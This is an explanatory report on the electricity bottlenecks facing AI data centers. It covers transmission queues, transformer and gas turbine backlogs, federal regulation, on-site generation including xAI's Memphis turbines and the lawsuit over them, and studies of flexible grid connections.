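ERCOT already has a long list of other lines to finish. Projects in engineering, routing, licensing or construction totaled $32.6 billion in February 2026, according to ERCOT's *System Planning Monthly Status Update* (2026). Utilities expected to complete $7.5 billion of them during the rest of the year. At that pace, finishing the list would take more than four years. ERCOT was also reviewing proposals for another $29 billion. These totals exclude the lines that Batch Zero will require.

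### Transformers

Large transformers are scarce because few factories make them and they are built to order. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average lead time in mid-2025 at 128 weeks (about two and a half years) for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the ones that connect a power plant's generators to the grid. In 2021 the wait was about a year.

How much the wait for a transformer delays a project depends on when the developer orders it. If a power-plant developer waits for a 34-month study to end and then orders a transformer that takes 144 weeks, the two waits add up to more than five and a half years. If the developer ordered it when the study began, the transformer would arrive just before the study ended.

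Ordering a transformer early is risky, because the study may show that the site needs a different one or can't connect at all. But even a large transformer costs only millions of dollars, a tiny part of a big data center's budget, so AI companies can easily take that risk. Ordering early also helps them under ERCOT's rules, because a purchase order for equipment with a long lead time helps prove that a project is serious.

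If factories are already full, a developer that orders a transformer before it needs one gets it sooner by making another buyer wait longer, so only more factory capacity can shorten the wait for everyone. Speculative buyers can also fill the factories' order books, much as they fill the grid queue.

### FERC and the missing fast lane

Developers hoped that the federal government would speed up connections. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to take charge of connecting loads above 20 MW to the transmission grid, and to act by the end of April 2026. States had mostly controlled these connections. In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to write clearer rules for data centers beside power plants.

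In its main decision, on June 18, 2026, FERC told six regional grid operators to change their rules for connecting large loads or explain why they shouldn't have to, according to Industrial Info Resources' *FERC to RTOs*. FERC had found that the existing rules appeared inadequate for data centers. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would impose its own solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

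The order put pressure on the operators but did not create a single national process for data centers. Each operator could propose different rules, which FERC would then have to review. FERC has approved some changes. According to a headline in Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*, these include a service at the Southwest Power Pool, in the central United States, for large loads that don't need guaranteed transmission.

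PJM proposed a plan that would let it cut power to large loads that hadn't brought enough new generation to match their demand. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* that FERC rejected most of it in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared to discriminate between customers. The decision spared data centers one set of restrictions but left them without settled rules on the country's largest grid.

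Allsup (2026) reports in *Data centers aren’t getting the federal fast lane they hoped for* that by the end of November, developers faced more fractured rules than ever. A company planning sites in several regions has to follow each grid operator's process as well as state rules on electricity service, power lines and who pays for them. FERC can change some of the rules for connecting, but it can't approve most power lines or speed up transformer deliveries. It also has almost no authority over ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, because the Texas grid has few links to other states, so FERC's June order didn't help the 474 GW waiting to connect there.

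## How much does the gas turbine backlog limit new supply?

Utilities and data-center developers want new gas plants because they can run day and night, but the largest turbine makers have sold most of their output through about 2030. Their factories are expanding by perhaps 7 to 11 percent a year, while AI's demand for power roughly doubles. Data centers can currently count on probably 9 to 25 GW of firm capacity a year from new turbines.

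### How a heavy-duty turbine works

A gas turbine compresses air, burns natural gas in it, and lets the hot gas expand through rows of blades that spin a generator. Heavy-duty turbines are large and built to run in one place for decades. The biggest produce more than 400 MW each, nearly enough for the Hawesville data center. Makers also sell aeroderivatives, smaller turbines based on jet engines.

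A simple-cycle plant releases its exhaust while it is still very hot. A 400 MW turbine that turns 42 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity burns about 950 MW of gas and wastes 550 MW, mostly in the exhaust. A combined-cycle plant sends that exhaust through a boiler, called a heat recovery steam generator, and the steam drives a second turbine. If the steam turbine adds 190 MW, the plant produces 590 MW from the same gas, and its efficiency rises to 62 percent.

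Developers in a hurry prefer simple-cycle plants, or small combined-cycle plants with one gas turbine and one steam turbine, according to *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle* (Luckow, 2026). A shortage of gas turbines should favor combined-cycle plants because they get almost 50% more power from each one, but the boiler and steam turbine take longer to build.

### Blades, forgings and trained workers

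The parts nearest the flame are the hardest to make. In the most advanced turbines, the gas is hotter than the melting point of the blades, so each blade needs fine air channels inside and a ceramic coating outside. To form the channels, a foundry pours molten nickel alloy around a ceramic core of the same shape, then dissolves the core. It cools the most heavily stressed blades slowly from one end so that each forms a single crystal, because ordinary metal contains many crystals and tends to crack along the boundaries between them when it is very hot.

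BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook* finds that the limits on production now lie mostly in the stages before final assembly. The constraints it lists are single-crystal blades, large forgings, special alloys, generators, control systems, heat recovery boilers and skilled labor. Bobby Noble, who manages gas turbine research at EPRI, warns that bringing in new casting and coating suppliers too quickly could make parts less reliable and shorter-lived.

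Turbines already in operation also need new blades. GE Vernova, the American company that took over General Electric's power business, had 130 of its most advanced turbines in operation in mid-2026 and another 195 under contract, according to *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026). A turbine that runs constantly needs a major overhaul about every four years, which means about 33 overhauls a year now and 81 once all the turbines are running. Germany's Siemens Energy is expanding its own casting operations, but its chief executive, Christian Bruch, said the vast majority of the parts would go to turbines already in service.

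### Firm orders and reserved slots

The turbine backlog consists of turbines that customers have ordered but not received. Makers often report it together with slot reservations, which are places in the production line that customers have paid to hold without placing a firm order. In mid-2026, GE Vernova had more gigawatts in reservations than in firm orders.

The table's figures are in gigawatts and come from GE Vernova, Patel and Ehsan (2026), in *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%*. Mitsubishi's figure covers only large turbines.

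| Maker | Date | Firm orders | Slot reservations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | December 2025 | no figure | no figure | 83 |
| GE Vernova | June 2026 | 53 | 63 | 116 |
| GE Vernova | September 2026 | no figure | no figure | 122 |
| Siemens Energy | June 2026 | 69 | 26 | 95 |
| Mitsubishi | June 2026 | 35 | no figure | 35 |

In June the three companies had 157 GW of firm orders and at least 89 GW of reservations, for a total of at least 246 GW. BloombergNEF puts the world's turbine manufacturing capacity at about 67 GW a year, of which these companies have 66 percent, or 44 GW. At that rate, they would need about three and a half years to fill the firm orders and more than five and a half to fill the reservations as well.

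Most of this backlog is very recent. Noble counts 100.3 GW of orders worldwide in 2025, up from 58.2 GW in 2024. Wood Mackenzie put orders at 110 GW in late 2025, against manufacturing capacity of 60 to 70 GW a year, according to Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis*. At those rates, the backlog grows by 40 to 50 GW a year.

### Delivery dates and prices

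GE Vernova was taking reservations for 2031 in July 2026 and sold several slots for 2032 over the following months. Its production plan roughly explains these dates. The company shipped 5 GW between July and September, a rate of 20 GW a year, and plans to make 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If output stays at 20 GW in 2027 and reaches 27 GW in 2029, GE Vernova would ship about 106 GW of its backlog by the end of 2030. The remaining 16 GW would fill about half of 2031.

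The wait for a Siemens Energy gas turbine was about three years in August, according to Jaffe's *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (2026). Mitsubishi was mostly promising delivery between 2028 and 2030 for its newest orders. But its head for Europe, the Middle East and Africa said the company was signing contracts for delivery in 2031 to 2034, according to S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026).

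GE Vernova says a heavy-duty gas turbine may need 18 months of work at the site after delivery, so one that ships in 2031 might start running in 2032 or 2033. An aeroderivative turbine can be ready in about six months, and some developers use these and other small generators while they wait.

Wood Mackenzie expects turbines to cost $600 per kilowatt by 2027, up 195 percent from about $200 in 2019. GE Vernova expects the price per kilowatt on its 2026 orders to be about 50 percent higher than on its 2025 orders. Noble says the price of a gas turbine has risen from $2,000 to roughly $3,000 per kilowatt in six months, but that is five times Wood Mackenzie's figure and probably covers a complete power plant.

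### How many gigawatts a year could go to AI?

Total turbine production sets the upper limit on new gas capacity. BloombergNEF expects manufacturing capacity to grow from 67 to 102 GW a year by 2030, based on announced expansions at 44 assembly plants. According to Luckow, S&P Global's analysts expect growth of only about 30 percent, which would raise BloombergNEF's starting figure of 67 GW to about 87 GW a year.

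Data centers' share of these turbines is much less certain. About 20 percent of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas customers are buying for data centers, according to both Ehsan and ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). This is a share of customers, so the share of gigawatts could be different. It also appears to leave out utilities that order turbines to supply data centers through the grid. If utilities and other traditional customers have 80 percent of the orders and use a quarter of those turbines for data centers, data centers' total share is 40 percent.

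Siemens Energy's forecast supports a similar figure. The company expects a world market of 110 to 120 GW a year, of which 70 to 80 GW doesn't depend on AI, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). The remaining 30 to 50 GW is 27 to 42 percent of the market.

A turbine's firm capacity is also lower than its rating, partly because hot summer air is thinner and less of it passes through the machine. A campus that has to keep running when one of its five equal turbines fails can count on only 80 percent of their combined rating. The table assumes that firm capacity is 75 to 90 percent of the rating.

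| | 2026, low | 2026, high | 2030, low | 2030, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World turbine output (GW) | 60 | 70 | 87 | 102 |
| Share for data centers | 20% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Turbines for data centers (GW) | 12 | 28 | 17 | 41 |
| Share counted as firm | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| Firm capacity for data centers (GW) | 9 | 25 | 13 | 37 |

Raising the share going to data centers from the low case to the high case doubles the result, while each of the other two assumptions changes it by about 20 percent. Nearly all of the capacity would serve AI, since Gartner expects conventional servers' electricity use to barely change.

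The high figure for 2026 is probably too high. Factories are now shipping many turbines that customers ordered before the AI boom increased demand for them, so data centers' share of deliveries may be well below their share of new orders. Turbines shipped in 2030 will mostly start running in 2031 or 2032.

The table may understate new supply because makers' totals apparently leave out the steam turbines in combined-cycle plants. Mitsubishi's 80 large turbines on order average about 440 MW, roughly the output of a big gas turbine alone. If half of the data-center turbines went into combined-cycle plants, data-center turbines as a whole would provide about a quarter more power than the table shows.

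The United States accounted for 43 percent of world orders in 2025 by Noble's count, and Bruch expects it to make up about half of the market. At those shares, the country would get 26 to 35 GW of turbines a year at present output. If data centers took a fifth of these, they would gain only 4 to 6 GW of firm capacity a year after the same allowance for heat and breakdowns. But data-center buyers are concentrated in the United States, so their share there is probably well above a fifth.

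### Why makers expand cautiously

Turbine makers have seen orders collapse before. US power companies ordered huge numbers of turbines in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and when the boom ended, the makers had far more factory capacity than they needed. US orders averaged less than 10 GW a year over the past two decades, compared with 51 GW of heavy-duty turbines in 2025. BloombergNEF says that past slumps led to plant closures, mergers and bankruptcies. The last slump was recent. POWER Magazine's *Gas Power's Boom Sparks a Turbine Supply Crunch* quotes a person in the industry as saying that gas turbines "were dead in 2022–2023."

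A new factory pays off only if demand lasts for many years (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2025), and forecasts disagree about whether it will. Luckow expects the world to add 96 GW of gas plants in 2030 but only about 60 GW annually after that. If manufacturers could produce 102 GW a year by then, about 40 percent of their capacity would be idle. Mitsubishi expects orders to average 70 GW a year over the next five years, which would also leave much of the new capacity idle. Siemens Energy's forecast of 110 to 120 GW a year would use all the planned capacity.

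The companies are therefore mostly adding machines and workers to existing plants. GE Vernova had installed about 325 new machines in its gas turbine factories by July and expected to have nearly 400 by the end of the year. It began hiring and training workers about a year before it raised output from 15 to 20 GW. Moses Sutton, an analyst at BNP Paribas, said GE Vernova's expansion to 30 GW depends on customers with reservations, and future customers, placing firm orders.

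Mitsubishi plans to raise gas turbine shipments by at least 30 percent by fiscal 2028 and may then add another 50 percent, which would bring them to about twice the 2024 level. Its factory used to build turbines in the order customers bought them. It can save time by making five to ten of the same model in a row, which costs far less than a new building and carries little risk if orders fall.

Turbine makers are cautious about expanding partly because of past slumps and partly because scarcity is very profitable. They have little to gain from building so many turbines that prices fall. The operating margin of GE Vernova's power business, before interest, tax and depreciation, rose by eight percentage points in a year to 21.4 percent. Bruch said Siemens Energy puts "value over volume" and saw no reason to change its expansion plan.

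### Can AI companies pay to move up the line?

AI companies can easily afford to pay more for turbines. At $600 per kilowatt, the turbines for a 1 GW plant cost $600 million, or 2 percent of the cost of a $30 billion data center. A year's delay would cost about $2 billion in rent at Hawesville's rates, so a developer could pay more than four times the usual price to get turbines a year earlier and still save money. Siemens Energy says that customers pay extra for faster delivery, especially for data centers, and that speed now matters more to them than efficiency.

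But other customers then have to wait longer, as they do for transformers. Bruch said in August that so much turbine capacity had gone to data centers and the United States that many other buyers had postponed their decisions. Noble notes that some utilities are keeping old coal plants open in the meantime. This leaves more turbines for AI but doesn't increase total output.

Taking turbines from other customers can speed up AI's growth only for a while. If data centers now get 20 percent of the world's turbines, they could double their supply by taking 40 percent, and double it again by taking 80 percent. After that, their supply could grow only as fast as turbine factories expanded. Governments would probably object long before data centers reached 80 percent, since utilities need turbines to prevent blackouts.

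High prices also bring in new supply, though slowly. GE Vernova is using customers' advance payments to secure the parts it needs to reach 30 GW. Italy's Ansaldo Energia has returned to the US market, and South Korea's Doosan Enerbility is more than doubling its capacity because of American orders. Still, makers outside the largest three account for only about 7 GW of the 35 GW that BloombergNEF expects the industry to add by 2030.

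Duprey (2026) reports in *Shortage of Turbines Drives Market for Second-Hand Market for AI Data Centers* that developers are also buying used turbines and entire power plants. Repairing a retired turbine adds to the total power supply, while buying a plant that is already running only diverts its electricity from other users.

### Did the shortage begin to ease in late 2026?

GE Vernova signed 52 GW of orders and reservations in the first nine months of 2026, including 20 GW in the second quarter and 11 GW in the third. That implies about 21 GW in the first quarter. New signings fell by almost half from the second quarter to the third. Wood Mackenzie had predicted in April that orders would peak in 2026.

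Even so, the company signed more than twice as much as it shipped in the third quarter, and its backlog grew by 6 GW. It expects to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of the year. That would require signing about 13 GW in the fourth quarter, assuming it ships another 5 GW. Orders may also have slowed because the company has fewer early slots left to sell, and buyers with a choice might well wait before paying for a turbine that won't arrive until 2032.

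GE Vernova expects its price per kilowatt to be lower in the fourth quarter than in the third, but it attributes this to a different mix of turbines, so the drop isn't good evidence of weaker demand. In November, Siemens Energy's executives said high demand could last through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). They have an obvious interest in saying so, but GE Vernova's longer delivery dates support their forecast for now.

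Waits could shorten even if the backlog stays the same size. If the three largest makers expand as BloombergNEF expects, they will be able to produce about 71 GW a year by 2030. Their 246 GW backlog would then take about three and a half years to build instead of more than five and a half.

Canceled reservations could shorten the wait sooner than new factories could. If customers gave up half of the 63 GW of reservations they held with GE Vernova in June, they would free more than a year and a half of production at the company's current rate. Buyers with firm projects could then take those production slots. A fall in AI investment is one likely cause of cancellations, but it would also reduce the number of data centers that need turbines.

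## How do developers get power without waiting for the grid?

Developers who can't wait for a full grid connection can generate power on site, or connect sooner by agreeing to use less when the grid is strained. US data centers had about 2.5 GW of on-site generation in July 2026, out of roughly 90 GW planned. Flexible connections could make room for about 76 GW of new demand, by one estimate, but utilities are only starting to offer them.

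### Small turbines, piston engines and fuel cells

Manufacturers have already sold most of the heavy-duty turbines they will build through about 2030, so on-site projects use smaller machines. *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas's review of 59 US projects for the energy-data firm Cleanview, found only one that planned to use heavy-duty turbines.

The quickest option is a gas turbine on a trailer. GE Vernova says it can install a 35 MW unit in 14 days, but the customer first has to find an available one. Aeroderivative turbines for permanent sites take longer. Crusoe, which is building a campus for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, ordered ten in December 2024 and finished installing ten turbines there in January 2026. Epoch AI puts the time from order to operation at 18 to 24 months for small simple-cycle turbines and 36 to 48 months for large combined-cycle plants.

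Piston engines burn gas in cylinders, as a truck engine burns diesel, to turn a generator. Caterpillar's engines each produce roughly 2 MW and can start in under ten seconds. The developer of the 2 GW Monarch campus in West Virginia ordered about a thousand of them in January 2026, for delivery between September 2026 and August 2027. Nobody has yet run these engines at this scale.

Fuel cells turn natural gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They still release carbon dioxide but avoid most of the nitrogen oxides, which form when a flame heats air and contribute to smog. Nebius, a company that rents out AI computing, signed a contract with the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy in May 2026 and expected the first units to start running later that year.

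The table uses figures from Thomas and Epoch AI.

| Power source | Time from order | Pollution | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trailer-mounted turbines | Weeks to months, if available | High without added controls | Few for rent; they waste fuel |
| New aeroderivative turbines | 13 to 24 months | Depends on controls | Full order books |
| Piston engines | 8 to 19 months to delivery | Depends on controls | 240 to 500 engines per gigawatt |
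| Fuel cells | Under a year for a small order | About 92% less nitrogen oxides than turbines | Limited factory output |
| Solar, batteries and gas backup | About 2 years, as proposed | Low, except when the backup runs | Land, and a nearly full-size gas plant |

### What on-site power costs

The cost of a megawatt-hour depends mainly on the price of the generator, how long it runs, and its fuel. In December 2025 Crusoe ordered 1.21 GW of turbines for $1.25 billion from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power generator. That is about $1.03 million per megawatt. A turbine running at 80 percent of its rated output for ten years produces about 70,000 MWh per megawatt of capacity, so the purchase price adds about $15 to the cost of each megawatt-hour.

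Fuel adds about $33 per MWh, bringing the total to $48, assuming that gas costs $4 per million British thermal units and the turbine turns 41 percent of the gas's energy into electricity. If the developer uses the turbine for only two years and can't resell it, the total rises to $107. Both totals leave out installation, maintenance, interest and spare machines. S&P Global describes the full cost of on-site power as steep.

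Fuel cells cost more to buy but use less gas. The utility American Electric Power spent $2.65 billion on Bloom fuel cells, apparently for an installation of up to 900 MW in Wyoming. On the same assumptions, the purchase price adds $42 per MWh, and fuel adds about $25 if the cells are 55 percent efficient. Piston engines are about as efficient as small turbines, so their fuel costs are similar.

Developers accept higher fuel costs from portable gas turbines so they can start sooner. Combined-cycle plants can be about 1.5 times as efficient, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. At the same gas price, that would save a 1 GW site about $100 million a year.

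### Keeping a site running without the grid

When a power plant on the grid fails, hundreds of others can make up the loss. An off-grid data center needs its own spare generators. Suppose a 400 MW site uses 20 MW turbines, and each is out of service 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. With exactly 20 turbines, the site would have full power only 36 percent of the time. With 25, it would have full power for all but about 11 hours a year. Those five spares add 25 percent to the site's capacity, while a site that relied on a single 400 MW turbine would need a second one of the same size as backup.

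Nebius's contract allows for a similar margin. Bloom will install 328 MW of fuel cells but guarantee only about 250 MW.

Generators at one site can also fail together, for example if the gas pipeline shuts down. Companies can tolerate an outage more easily when training a model than when serving customers, because they can save the model's progress and resume later. The power a training run draws can jump faster than a gas engine can respond, so many sites add batteries. A 350 MW plant for Meta in Bowling Green, Ohio, will have batteries that can deliver 339 MW for two hours.

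### Solar with batteries and gas backup

In December 2024, Baranko and colleagues proposed building data centers of 100 MW to 1 GW in the American Southwest and powering them mainly with off-grid solar. According to Epoch AI, they estimated that the region had room for more than 1,000 GW and that a large site could start in about two years, without waiting for a grid study.

A 1 GW data center would need about 4.8 GW of panels to run on solar alone, before battery losses. It uses 24 GWh a day, and sunny parts of the country get the equivalent of about five hours of full sun. At Epoch AI's figure of 30 square kilometers per gigawatt, the panels would cover about 144 square kilometers, more than twice the area of Manhattan. The site would also need about 14 GWh of batteries to get through a 14-hour night.

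Gas backup lets the developer build fewer panels and batteries. But after several cloudy days the gas generators have to carry nearly the whole load, so the developer has to buy almost as many of them as for a site without solar. The panels mainly save fuel, worth about $33 per MWh in the example above, and reduce pollution. As of December 2025, Epoch AI knew of no plans for a gigawatt-scale data center powered mainly by solar.

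### xAI's first Memphis data center

Elon Musk's company xAI (renamed SpaceXAI after SpaceX bought it in February 2026) was the first to power a very large AI data center with gas generators on trailers. Ostrovsky says it took 122 days to reach 140 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives a similar figure, based partly on satellite images. It dates the first construction to April 24, 2024, and lists 139 MW of IT power by September 2, 131 days later.

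xAI used an empty Electrolux factory, which a company had bought in December 2023, according to *The Factory That Changed Everything*, a blog post about the project. The first phase took about nine months from that purchase.

The factory had only an 8 MW grid connection, which the local utility agreed to raise to 50 MW and later to 150 MW. The gas generators began arriving in June 2024. On May 1, 2025, a new substation began supplying 150 MW from the grid, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025).

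The generators let xAI start the first phase about eight months early. Thomas estimates that the same data center would have opened in 2031 if xAI had built it in Virginia and waited for the grid, but Memphis connected it far sooner. Eight months of 150 MW would still be worth about $200 million at Hawesville's rent.

By May 2026 the site probably had 300 MW of grid power, and xAI had kept 12 turbines totaling about 198 MW, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*.

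### A larger plant across the state line

xAI's second Memphis data center, Colossus 2, is much larger. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts its IT power at 946 MW in August 2026. In May it had no grid power at all, and its electricity came from turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The plant had 27 temporary turbines with a capacity of 495 MW at the end of 2025. By July 2026 it had 69, with a capacity of about 1,775 MW.

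The legal dispute is about whether these turbines needed air permits. The federal Clean Air Act requires a permit before anyone builds a major stationary source of pollution. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that its turbines were exempt because they sat on trailers and each would stay less than a year.

xAI had already faced the same question in Memphis. In January 2025 it applied for a permit for 15 turbines. In April the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) photographed 35 from the air, and thermal images showed more than 30 running. The county approved the 15-turbine permit in July. SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* links the removal of the other turbines to its threat to sue in June. But the Chamber had announced in May that they were leaving because the grid connection was ready, so the threat may have mattered less than SELC suggests.

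In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency said that even temporary turbines could need permits. In April, the NAACP, a civil rights organization represented by the Southern Environmental Law Center and Earthjustice, sued xAI over the Southaven plant. The Justice Department tried to end the case, arguing that shutting off the power would harm national security, but the court refused to end it on October 19.

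On October 30, Judge Debra Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the lawsuit (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She found that the state had given xAI fair notice of its view, but that the court didn't have to follow that view and the plant was not a mobile source. The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't shut the turbines down.

The NAACP is seeking penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If a court counted each of the 27 turbines in the complaint as a violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or about $41 million a day, for computing at the two Memphis data centers. Fines alone would therefore probably not deter a company from doing this again, but an order to stop the turbines could.

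SpaceXAI has agreed with the state to remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas* (2026). A permitted plant of 41 permanent turbines will replace them but produce only 1.2 GW. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1,531 MW of IT power in early 2027. At Epoch AI's usual ratio of facility power to IT power, the whole facility would need more than 2 GW. SpaceXAI has ordered another 1.9 GW of heavy-duty turbines from Doosan, and the Memphis utility has studied grid connections of 260 MW to 1.1 GW.

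### Air pollution near the turbines

The 27 turbines in the lawsuit could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. That is about 0.8 pounds per MWh if they run at full power all year. WPLN's *This data center rivals TVA’s largest coal plant for climate pollution* reports that the Southaven turbines produce more nitrogen oxides than any facility in Tennessee, Mississippi or Arkansas.

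How much pollution people breathe depends on the wind and on how close they live to the turbines. At TIME's request, University of Tennessee researchers used satellite data to compare the air in South Memphis before and after the first turbines arrived in June 2024. Average nitrogen dioxide levels rose 3 percent, and peak levels immediately around the data center rose 79 percent.

A computer-modeling study found a smaller effect in neighborhoods 2.5 and 6.8 miles from the site. The turbines raised fine-particle levels there by only about 1 percent, and nitrogen dioxide stayed below national limits (The Mainstream, 2025). Two days of air sampling in June 2025 matched the model. The studies are compatible, because a large rise in peaks next to the site may barely change averages a few miles away. But two days of sampling could easily miss those peaks.

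Both studies covered the first data center, and the Southaven plant is several times larger. Taylor Logsdon, who lives nearby, installed three air monitors, and over four months they recorded fine particles above the EPA's daily standard about a third of the time. The monitors couldn't measure how much came from the turbines. Scientific American also cites an acoustics firm's finding that the plant's low-frequency noise could be four to 16 times as loud as a quiet suburb.

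### How much on-site power is running

Announced projects are far larger than the ones producing electricity. Thomas counted US projects as of mid-2026:

| Status of the power plant | Projects | Megawatts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | 4 | 1,990 | 2.2% |
| Under construction | 6 | 1,094 | 1.2% |
| Permitted | 16 | 32,476 | 36% |
| Announced | 33 | 53,291 | 60% |

About three-quarters of the operating capacity belonged to SpaceXAI. The rest was in Abilene and at a site in Virginia that Vantage Data Centers has run entirely on its own turbines since September 2025. Thomas counted about 1,300 MW at Southaven in May. Replacing that with the state's July figure of 1,775 MW raises the operating total to about 2.5 GW.

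In March, BloombergNEF found about the same amount of on-site gas power at data centers worldwide, 2 GW, with 114 GW planned. According to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026), BloombergNEF counted around 7.5 GW as under construction, far more than Thomas did. Thomas gets a similar total, 7.8 GW, by including sites where builders have started on the data center but not necessarily on its power plant.

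Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* forecasts that about 3 GW of these plants will be operating by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 GW a year later. The 13 GW figure assumes that every project with a signed customer stays on schedule. New Mexico has already blocked a gas pipeline for a planned 2.45 GW plant serving OpenAI, and Nebius has struggled to get an air permit in New Jersey. Fermi America, which planned up to 17 GW in Texas, can't raise the money to build because it has no tenant.

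A forecast from Enverus also suggests that most of the announced capacity won't appear soon. *Behind-the-meter generation forecast* (Haubert, 2026) reports that Enverus expects on-site power to serve 22.5 GW of new US data-center demand from 2026 to 2030, or about 36 percent of the total. That averages 4.5 GW a year.

### Small machines now have a backlog too

Crusoe turned to Boom Supersonic for turbines because it had already "bought all the turbines we can get," according to Crusoe co-founder Cully Cavness. Boom doesn't expect to deliver any before 2027. The rental market is also small. SpaceXAI's orders, at roughly 1.1 GW, make up about two-thirds of the order book at Solaris, which rents out turbines.

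Bloom could make 1 GW of fuel cells a year in mid-2026 and planned to reach 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. Its deals with Oracle and Nebius, together with the Wyoming project, total up to about 4 GW, or two years of production at the higher rate. Caterpillar has 6 GW of engine orders for two campuses.

These waits are still shorter than the roughly five years for a heavy-duty turbine. Engine and fuel-cell makers also use different factories from the large turbine makers, so they can add power without delaying heavy-duty turbine orders. But a developer ordering a gigawatt today can't expect to repeat xAI's four months, which depended on already-built generators.

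### Why a grid built for peak hours has room

A grid has spare capacity most of the time because its owners build it for the highest demand of the year. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) found that average demand across 22 US grid areas was 53 percent of the peak.

Suppose a grid can serve 100 GW and data centers want to add 10 GW. On an ordinary summer afternoon other customers use 85 GW, so the grid can supply everyone. On the hottest afternoon other customers use 97 GW, and the data centers have to cut their use by 7 GW. If the data centers agree to do that for a few hours a year, the grid can accept them without new power plants.

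CSIS's *Power Access for AI* explains that planners usually assume instead every large customer will draw full power in the worst hour. They therefore require enough new lines and equipment for all 10 GW, even if the customer owns batteries or generators. Arushi Sharma Frank, who wrote the paper, advises Emerald AI, which sells software for flexible data centers. She acknowledges that planners currently have no good way to verify that a data center will cut its use as promised.

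The Nicholas Institute (2026), the Duke University center behind the 2025 study, defines flexibility as a binding commitment to use less power when a utility or grid operator orders it. The customer can meet this commitment by pausing work, moving it to another data center, or switching to its own batteries and generators.

### The Duke University study

Norris and colleagues used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for grid areas with 95 percent of US peak demand. For each area they took the highest summer and winter demand in those nine years as the limit. They then added a constant new load to every hour and calculated how much of it would exceed the limit:

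share of energy cut = sum over all hours of max(0, existing demand + new load − seasonal limit) ÷ (new load × 8,760)

They increased the new load until this share, averaged over the nine years, reached a chosen level. The results for the whole country were:

| Share of yearly energy cut | Room for new load | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
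| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1.0% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5.0% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

A 0.25 percent cut in annual electricity use equals about 22 hours without power. Spread over 85 hours, the cut would average about a quarter of the load, but it would exceed half in roughly one in eight of those hours.

If a 1 GW data center idled its chips to cut its annual power use by 0.25 percent, it would waste $12 to $20 million of depreciation a year. A 1.0 percent cut would waste four times as much. Both losses are small compared with the value of connecting a year earlier, which is roughly $2 billion at Hawesville's rent. Many sites could avoid the losses by using batteries. At the 0.25 percent level, a battery would need to supply about 440 MWh during an average interruption, less than the battery capacity Meta plans to install at its 350 MW plant in Ohio.

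### What the study leaves out

The study's largest omission is the limits of power lines. It treats each grid area as a single point where any power plant can serve any customer. A 1 GW campus could stay within its region's limit and still overload the line to its substation. Norris and colleagues say their results therefore can't show how much load a grid could actually connect.

The study's estimates don't account for how quickly power plants can start and change their output. The study also applies the summer limit to spring and fall, when utilities often shut plants for maintenance and have less power available. Because the results are averages over nine years, a severe winter could bring much longer cuts than the table shows.

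Other simplifications make the estimate too low. Grid operators keep reserves above the highest demand they have seen, and real data centers don't draw full power every hour.

Even if the estimate is right, the grid has little room for new loads in the places where developers most want to build. Norris and colleagues find room for 18 GW in PJM's territory and 10 GW in ERCOT's if the new loads cut their annual electricity use by 0.5 percent. ERCOT had about 205 GW of large loads eligible for its first group study in July 2026.

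### Trials and contracts

Google has the most experience with reducing data centers' power use when the grid is strained. It has delayed non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in Oregon, Nebraska, the southeastern United States, Europe and Taiwan. It has since signed agreements to reduce its data centers' demand in Indiana and Tennessee, according to Epoch AI.

In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, Emerald AI's software cut the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25 percent for three hours while keeping the most urgent jobs running. The cut was about as deep as the average one in the Duke study and lasted longer. But the cluster used well under a megawatt, so the trial doesn't prove that a gigawatt campus could do the same.

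The company Verrus has tested a larger system with the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, using a 70 MW data-center test site. The test showed that equipment other than the AI chips could cut power quickly and that the site could disconnect smoothly from the grid. EPRI is running further trials with Google, Oracle, Nvidia and several utilities.

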